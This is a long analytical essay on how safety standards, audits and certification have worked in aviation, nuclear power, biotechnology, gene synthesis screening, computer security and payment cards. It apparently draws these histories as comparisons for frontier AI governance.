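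Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Aviation therefore relies on a process standard, DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The first edition dates from 1982. The developer assigns the software one of five levels according to how its failure would affect the aircraft, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A requires the developer to meet 71 objectives, and level E none. At level A, the tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within it can change the outcome on its own. Engineers must also be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

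The FAA accepts the software standard DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documentation and outside review have helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but it doesn't measure that effect. The standard's safety benefit is also hard to isolate, because every maker of airliner software follows DO-178C or something close to it, which leaves no comparison group.

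Aviation also has a systematic way of finding out where its rules are wrong. Under an international agreement, governments investigate serious accidents to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator's rules. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the board concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. The rules had concentrated on keeping sparks out of tanks. The FAA took until 2008 to require airlines to make the vapour less flammable as well, so that a spark would be less likely to destroy the aircraft.

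Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimated that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulation explains only part of this improvement, since jet engines, navigation and flight simulators also got better. But regulators made some of the new equipment compulsory, and engineers learned from accident reports which problems to solve, so crediting technology and standards separately would be artificial.

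The International Air Transport Association (IATA), an industry group, introduced a safety audit of airlines' operations in 2003. Auditors check an airline's management, training, maintenance and flight operations against common standards, normally every two years, and IATA requires all its members to pass. Airlines use the results when deciding whose flights to sell under their own names, so a carrier that fails can lose business. In 2018, according to IATA, audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.16 for other airlines.

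The comparison does not show that the audit halved the accident rate. Audited airlines tend to be larger and richer, and many come from countries with strong regulators. Well-run airlines also pass more easily, so selection could explain much of the gap. To estimate the audit's contribution, researchers would need to follow similar airlines before and after they joined, or compare airlines that barely passed with those that barely failed.

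The Boeing 737 MAX then showed that a strong system of standards can fail when it relies on a wrong assumption. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320 in 2010, and Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a model from the 1960s. Boeing wanted the new version to handle like the old one so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training for pilots. The engines changed how the aircraft behaved at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

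MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading repeatedly triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification and the safety assessment behind it were mistaken. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in ordinary flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. That classification permitted a design with one sensor. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some FAA officials reviewing the aircraft did not learn of the change.

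American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the regulator's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. They therefore face the same conflict of interest as a certifier hired by the firm it audits. A US House committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated staff had perceived undue pressure. The rival's lead in the market had made delay expensive, as the race model would predict, but we cannot tell from this case how much competition reduced Boeing's care.

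Feedback from accidents was also too slow. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event and leave pilots enough control to override it. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020. That December, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over which employees could exercise delegated powers and barred managers from interfering with them, but it kept the system of delegation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers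 had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The type certificate covers the aircraft's design, but this was a production failure. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue final certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and returned part of that power only in 2025.

### Nuclear power

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. American designers took precautions against this from the start, including strong containment buildings to hold the material in if the fuel melted. Companies paid less attention to training operators and sharing news of near misses.

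On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment kept in most of the radioactive material. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had faced a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

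The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident. Its standards are mostly preventive process standards, such as those for how a plant trains staff, plans maintenance and learns from other plants' mistakes. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant, watching people work and reading records. The team then discusses its findings with the managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

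The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any reactor would turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Careful companies therefore had a selfish reason to discipline careless ones. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but reveals them to chief executives at a closed meeting, where an executive with a badly run plant faces the peers whose businesses he is endangering. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit problems, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO's reviewers are strict enough.

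Financial incentives reinforce the peer pressure. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly weakens these incentives. Kierans and colleagues explain that it caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available, but does not limit the actual harm. Since 1975, however, every reactor's owner has also had to contribute to compensation if an accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, so each company has some financial stake in the safety of the other companies' plants.

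Peer pressure did not always work. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the company that ran it did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then attacked the company's senior management, and its chairman and president soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator's power. INPO's reviewers could see more of a plant's daily work than government inspectors, but a company could ignore their advice until the NRC threatened its income.

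The plants' performance improved greatly. On average, American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent in the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor each year to fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979. These figures fit Rees's account, but output measures commercial success as well as safety, and core melts are so rare that a few decades without one at about a hundred reactors is only weak evidence that the plants became safer.

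The industry changed in other ways after 1979. The NRC imposed new requirements on equipment, training and emergency planning, and from the late 1990s electricity markets rewarded plants for running reliably. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that market reform and the sale of plants to specialised operators raised output by about 10 percent. All American nuclear utilities joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare them with similar non-members.

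INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a layer of cladding less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had been spreading for years, but neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

Because major accidents are rare, engineers also estimate their likelihood by calculation. Probabilistic risk assessment, which a large American study introduced to reactor safety in 1975, starts with events that could lead to damage, such as a loss of grid power. For each event, analysts work out which combinations of further failures would let the fuel melt, estimate how likely each combination is, and add up the results. The method can draw attention to neglected weaknesses. The 1975 study found that small leaks and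 human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks on which designers had concentrated. The accident at Three Mile Island was later found to be of that kind.

The total depends on whether analysts have listed the right events and understood how failures are connected. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 50,000 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and disables both generators. The risk of losing all power is then about 50 times greater than first calculated, even though the failure rates used were correct.

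On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. The loss of power destroyed three reactors. The operator, TEPCO, originally designed the plant for a wave of 3.1 metres and later raised the figure to 5.7. In 2008 its staff calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. One generator kept working because it was on higher ground and cooled by air, and it saved two other reactors.

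Japan had a nuclear regulator, detailed standards and international peer reviews, but none of these forced TEPCO to act on the new estimate. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while complying with formal procedures. An inspector who checked the plant against a 5.7-metre wave could have confirmed that it met the standard without asking whether 5.7 metres was enough.

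Regulators responded by requiring plants to prepare for events beyond those in the original design. In 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment to cool the fuel if an extreme event knocked out the permanent systems. The operators also set up two national depots that could send more. This mitigative standard came more than half a century after the first American commercial reactor began producing electricity. It can work without an exact prediction of the next wave's height, provided the equipment survives the wave and staff can connect it in time.

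## Case histories from biology: recombinant DNA, high-containment laboratories and gene synthesis

Engineers wrote most of their safety rules after accidents such as boiler explosions, aircraft crashes and reactor failures. When biologists learned to join genes from different species in the early 1970s, they wrote rules even though they had no accident to study and no good way to estimate the danger. Governments faced similar uncertainty later, when companies began to sell made-to-order DNA that a customer might use to build a virus.

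### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. A biologist can insert a foreign gene into a bacterium, which then copies the gene each time it divides. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the first concerns to Paul Berg's work at Stanford with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack feared that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the work.

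In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting had considered the hazards. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and no company had a product to sell, so complying meant giving up much less than it would have a few years later.

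The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under safeguards that matched the estimated hazard of each experiment, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976.

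The guidelines set two kinds of containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, and P2 added precautions such as avoiding fine sprays. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the corridor, so air flowed in when someone opened the door. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

The level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, depended on the bacterium used. EK1 allowed K-12, a standard strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a form of K-12 weakened so that only about one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm this weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

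A 100-millilitre flask can hold about 100 billion bacteria, so about 1,000 EK2 cells might survive if somebody poured the contents down a drain. Physical precautions still mattered, but the guidelines let researchers trade one kind of containment for the other. To copy random pieces of primate DNA, for example, a laboratory needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none. The NIH, however, paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. In the compliance inequality, the penalty was large because a biologist without grants could lose a laboratory. The chance of detection was fairly high because scientists publish their methods and their rivals read them closely. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and he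 lost federal grants as a result.

Companies that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines. In 1980 the NIH invited them to submit projects for voluntary review and promised to protect their trade secrets. Some cities went further. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate the day the NIH issued its guidelines, on whether to ban the research, which would have stopped work at Harvard and MIT. In 1977 the council instead made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies.

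In the race to make human insulin, the guidelines favoured one technique over another. A Harvard team that wanted to copy the gene from human tissue needed P4 facilities and had to travel to a government laboratory in England to find them in 1978, where contamination ruined its experiment. The start-up Genentech and its academic partners assembled the gene chemically, which the guidelines then restricted much less, and their bacteria produced human insulin that year.

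Meanwhile, scientists were running experiments to test whether the danger was real. In one set, NIH researchers working in a P4 laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, although the virus itself infected them easily. Specialists also concluded that the K-12 strain was too weak to become an epidemic germ by accident. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most routine experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

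Berg later credited the early caution with much of the technology's success, because a short pause and a common set of rules had calmed the public. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also treats the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. A less flattering interpretation is that biologists spent years guarding against a hazard that hardly existed. After the NIH relaxed the rules, researchers did far more experiments than before, with weaker safeguards, and no epidemic followed. The strictest containment levels therefore probably prevented few accidents, if any. But nobody could have known that in 1975, and the guidelines included a way to amend them, so the overestimate of the risk did not become permanent.

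The organisers of Asilomar also chose which dangers to discuss. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the purpose was to manage the risk of researchers accidentally creating harmful pathogens. The meeting set aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes. Participants also said little about who would profit, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists had reduced a political question to a technical one that they could answer themselves. The omission of weapons looks especially serious in hindsight, because in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Containment measures that protect the public from laboratory accidents do not stop a government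 from developing such weapons.

### High-containment laboratories

In 1984 the NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a manual that sorts work with microbes into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a sink and careful basic practice. At level 2, which covers germs such as salmonella, staff restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for steps that might create a spray. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis. Air flows into the laboratory from outside, and staff open samples only inside cabinets. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in sealed cabinets.

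The manual is advisory, but funding agencies can require grant recipients to follow it. For the most dangerous pathogens, the United States also has the Federal Select Agent Program. The program grew out of a law Congress passed in 1996, after a white supremacist obtained plague bacteria by mail. Congress strengthened it after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Anyone who possesses one of about 60 listed microbes and toxins must register with the government, admit its inspectors and let the FBI check the staff. Private companies must comply even if they receive no grants.

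The program's incident reports offer a rare chance to estimate how often laboratory workers become infected. Henkel, Miller and Weyant of the CDC reviewed the reports from 2004 to 2010 in a 2012 paper. Laboratories had reported 727 possible thefts, losses or releases, but investigators confirmed no thefts. Eleven workers became infected, but none died or infected anyone else. About 10,000 people had permission to handle the listed agents in a typical year, which implies roughly 1.6 infections per 10,000 people a year.

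The true infection rate may be higher than the reported one, because laboratories have to notice infections and then report them. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university did not report it. An outside watchdog uncovered the case the following year through a public records request. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Such penalties give laboratories a strong reason to report the infections they know about, but also a reason not to look for others.

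Canada's law covers many more laboratories. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009 and fully in force since December 2015, requires a licence for most work with microbes that can cause human disease, including common ones such as salmonella. It applies to companies and universities, whoever funds the work. Licence holders must report exposures as well as confirmed infections. In the first five full years, holders of roughly 1,000 licences reported about 40 to 90 exposure incidents a year.

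We cannot compare the Canadian and American figures directly, because Canada counts a broader set of microbes and one of its licences may cover a single room or a whole university. An American company that takes no federal money and handles only unlisted microbes has no comparable duty to report to a national biosafety regulator. The US government does not have a complete count of the country's level 3 laboratories. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says officials have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident. In Reedley, California, a city inspector discovered one in December 2022 after noticing a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse.

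Worldwide figures are weaker still. Blacksell and colleagues searched published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people infected in laboratories and 16 escapes of a pathogen. These are minimum counts, since many laboratories never publish their accidents. They can't be converted into infection rates, because nobody knows how many people worked with the pathogens. They also can't show how many infections the biosafety levels prevented, because that would require comparable rates from before the rules, and systematic reporting in the United States and Canada began only with the rules.

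### Gene synthesis

A DNA supplier can make a gene from a text file that a customer sends over the internet. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, recounts how a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat in 2006. A single segment is generally harmless, but a skilled person might reconstruct a virus from such segments.

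Five large DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017. Members compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that the protocol closely follows voluntary guidance from the US government. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

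The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures could be right if a few large companies do most of the business. For security, the number of firms that don't screen may matter more than their share of sales, because a dangerous order may be small.

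A firm outside the consortium has little commercial reason to start screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out that nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA and that investigators would struggle to trace one to its supplier. The strategy comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants mandatory screening. As with pollution control, the firm pays for a measure that mostly benefits other people. Software for checking sequences is free, but having a person check a customer costs about $14, or $1.18 with AI assistance, according to a study that IFP cites. A competitor that skips the check saves that money and may deliver sooner.

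Tests have found gaps in the industry's screening. IFP argues that screening could still deter attackers without covering every supplier, provided attackers cannot tell which ones screen. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. In IFP's model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers makes almost no difference, while the benefit grows quickly beyond 50 or 60 percent. These thresholds depend on guesses about how attackers behave, so they are much less certain than the general point that a few careful suppliers cannot protect everyone.

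The LoJack argument also complicates certification. Akerlof's honest seller wants a certificate that every buyer can see, but attackers could use a public list of suppliers that screen to avoid those suppliers. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove this problem, since nobody would need a list to find a compliant one.

An international standard, ISO 20688-2, deals mainly with the production and quality control of double-stranded DNA, the form that makes up genes. Peresson (2025), in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, describes its treatment of screening as an overview with few details. A supplier could follow the standard and still have to decide how thorough its screening should be.

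American policy on DNA screening has moved from advice towards requirements, with interruptions. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) starts with the government's voluntary guidance of 2010, which officials revised in 2023. Under a White House policy of April 2024, researchers with federal life sciences grants would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace those requirements, which left suppliers unsure what would follow.

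The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Severance and Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, set out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers, whereas the earlier arrangements relied on suppliers' own declarations.

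A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False claims of compliance may bring penalties under the law against defrauding the government. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later administration can rewrite the policy without congressional approval.

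Funding conditions worked well in 1976 because the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research. DNA suppliers now have many customers who take no federal money, and the policy does not cover their orders. A supplier that serves both groups may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers can carry on as before. The policy has also influenced some foreign firms. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to take back old ones.

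Only legislation could cover the private orders. A Senate bill of January 2026 would direct the Department of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Several American suppliers support a mandate, and some of their leaders signed an open letter asking for one in June 2026 (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Like DuPont, they would gain if their competitors faced the same rules. That gives them a motive to exaggerate the danger, but their account of the competition could still be right.

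Screening was still voluntary in the European Union in 2025. That December the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require it, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt the act before it takes effect. Britain has called mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced a bill. By IFP's count, about 70 percent of the firms that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the EU, and a third are in China alone. Western laws would therefore leave many suppliers uncovered unless Chinese firms also screened, either under Chinese law or to keep foreign customers.

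Even complete coverage might not be enough. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), whose organisation funds work on screening, welcome the American policy but warn that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

### How to assign a hazard level

Graded safeguards, which some AI companies have borrowed for their safety frameworks, require someone to decide which grade applies. For a familiar germ, past infections show how easily it spreads, how often it kills and whether doctors can treat it. The grade also depends on the task. In 2020 the CDC advised laboratories that they could test patients' samples for the COVID-19 virus at biosafety level 2 but should grow the virus only at level 3.

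There were no past infections on which to base the 1976 guidelines, so they used the source of the DNA as a rough substitute. They required the most containment for DNA from primates because it seemed most likely to carry viruses that could infect people. This turned out to be too cautious and scientists lost time, but the error was on the side of safety and later experiments corrected it.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. An army laboratory in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to researchers as harmless material. The radiation did not kill them all, and the laboratory's tests missed the survivors. By the time a company noticed in 2015, the army had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. The recipients could follow every rule for dead spores and still be in danger, because the tests behind the classification were wrong.

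Regulators also have to choose between listing hazards by name and describing them. A list is easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a freezer contains plague bacteria, but it leaves out anything new. In July 2026 the US government moved away from lists in its policy on high-risk biological research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that federally funded institutions must now assess all their life sciences research for dangerous outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, whichever organism it involves. The assessment depends on predicting an experiment's result in advance, and the scientist proposing the experiment has a reason to predict a harmless one. The policy therefore requires the institution and the government to review work that might have dangerous outcomes, with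 advice from an independent body.

DNA suppliers have the same difficulty with sequences. Under the 2024 rules, they were due to start screening on 13 October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. The November policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining both the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, so suppliers no longer have to work out their own definitions.

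## Case histories from computer security and finance

Unlike steam in a boiler, hackers and banks can adapt to a safety standard. Hackers study the defences they want to get past, and banks can rearrange their business to meet a rule without becoming safer. Computers and financial products also change quickly, so a standard may be out of date soon after a committee finishes it. Frontier AI has both problems, which makes computer security and finance a closer comparison than boilers or reactors.

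### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

By the late 1960s, American defence agencies wanted many people to share one computer, including people without clearance to read all the secrets stored on it. A panel of experts concluded that nobody could yet build a system that would reliably keep those secrets from uncleared users. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government first paid contractors to develop such systems and then, in the late 1970s, decided to grade commercial products instead. *New vistas on info-system security* describes a 1980 bargain under which computer companies would pay to develop secure operating systems and the government would evaluate them free of charge.

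A centre within the National Security Agency published criteria for rating the security of computer systems in 1983. According to Chokhani (1992), the Defense Department made a revised version its official standard in 1985, known as the Orange Book. The standard had seven classes, from D (minimal protection) up to A1. A C2 system had to make users log in, let them control who could open their files, and record what each user did. A B1 system also had to label information (as secret, for example) and stop any program from copying it to a place where someone without clearance could read it. A1 required a mathematical demonstration that the design enforced the security policy.

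Officials expected companies to start at C2 and work upwards, but few did. According to Lipner's figures, 76 evaluations were completed between 1984 and 1998, counting repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1. Government agencies bought few of the most secure systems, and commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of buyers. By then the government had accepted a lower standard and was telling agencies with national security information to use C2 systems by 1992.

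Companies had also misjudged how evaluators would interpret the Orange Book. An early draft named real products as examples of each class, but the final version left them out. IBM's RACF, a security add-on that the draft had listed under C2, received only C1, apparently because new files could contain remnants of deleted ones. Evaluators also demanded more design documents for the lower classes than the book seemed to require. Lipner says companies hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, not for the engineers building the product.

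Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied to standalone computers, while networks were spreading. European governments had also set up their own evaluations, so a company often had to pass two. In the late 1990s the United States and several other countries adopted a shared international standard, the Common Criteria, to replace both schemes.

Under the Common Criteria, a company described the security its product provided, chose a commercial laboratory to check these claims and negotiated the price. In the United States, a body run by the National Security Agency then reviewed the laboratory's work. The seven assurance levels indicated how thoroughly the claims had been checked, so a high level did not mean the product could withstand a strong attack. From July 2002, federal agencies had to buy evaluated products for national security systems.

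*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies took about six months on average to prepare the documents required before testing could begin. Each certificate covered one version of a product, so after an upgrade the company had to pay for a new evaluation or ask for a review of the changes. Ten of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products said the listed products were not the latest versions. A Cisco manager complained in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. Buyers might therefore have to choose between an old version with a certificate and a new one with fewer known flaws.

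If a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the company could withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Still, officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws and that each led to two or three fixes on average. But nobody had measured whether evaluated products were more secure in use, partly because confidentiality agreements kept the laboratories' findings private. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, quoted in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), saw some benefit in evaluation but called it "not cost-effective".

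In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better than others. He had reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later ran a security programme at Microsoft, so he knew evaluation from both sides, though software companies have their own reasons to dislike it. In 2014 the administrators of the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited the scheme to narrow tests of specific features. The login controls and activity records that C2 required are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway.

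### Payment cards

Card networks have more power over shops than the government had over software companies, because few shops can do without card payments. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) to protect card numbers from theft. Its twelve main requirements include firewalls, encryption, restricted access and regular testing.

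The networks enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. A network can fine the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank's contract lets it pass the fine on to the shop. In the worst case, the shop loses the right to accept cards. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year on one network need an annual assessment, usually by an outside assessor they choose and pay. Most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

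Thieves nevertheless stole card data from several large firms that had recently passed their security assessments. An assessor certified the supermarket chain Hannaford in February 2008 while intruders were already inside its network, stealing about 4.2 million card numbers. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for other businesses, passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had captured data from its customers' cards, later estimated at about 130 million. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began to steal 40 million card numbers. They got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and Target's staff did not act on alerts from their own security software.

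Visa said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached firm compliant at the time of the theft, and it removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms. Visa's claim may be true, but it is weak evidence of whether the standard prevents theft. PCI DSS contains hundreds of detailed requirements, so an investigator who looks hard enough after a theft will nearly always find a lapse. The three cases can't show whether the standard prevents theft either, because we would also need to know how often thieves robbed firms that had failed their assessments.

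The cases show that passing a yearly assessment is weak evidence that an organisation will stay compliant in the following months. Verizon, which sells such assessments, reported that only about 28 percent of the organisations it examined in 2019 were fully compliant at an interim check.

The card networks had clearer success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, American shops without chip readers generally had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit chip cards. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87 percent at shops that had installed the readers. Thieves turned to online purchases, where the chip offers no protection.

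### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common, unsophisticated attacks. The scheme requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. An organisation seeking the basic certificate assesses itself, and an outside body reviews its answers. For the "Plus" level, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

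Some government contracts require a Cyber Essentials certificate. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, 35 percent of users gave this as their main reason for first joining, making it the most common reason. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible. About 31 percent of large businesses had one, compared with 0.2 percent of businesses with fewer than ten staff.

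Pye Tait Consulting cite insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. The NCSC, the UK government's cyber security agency, later gave a figure of 92 percent, which came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The UK minister Feryal Clark cited this figure in a speech and said that the government "can now prove" the scheme's value.

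A lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that certification reduces claims. Suppose careful organisations make one claim a year per 100 policies and careless ones make ten, with or without a certificate. If all certified organisations are careful but only a fifth of the others are, the uncertified group makes 8.2 claims per 100 policies. Certified organisations then make 88 percent fewer claims even though certification has changed nothing. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the two groups already differed before one of them adopted the standard.

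Users of the scheme told Pye Tait Consulting it was highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without it, and Pye Tait suggested that these organisations might have been more inclined towards security to begin with. Certification bodies sent the survey to their own customers, so the users surveyed were not a random sample. Pye Tait did not use the number of successful attacks as a measure, since attacks may be infrequent and victims are often reluctant to disclose them.

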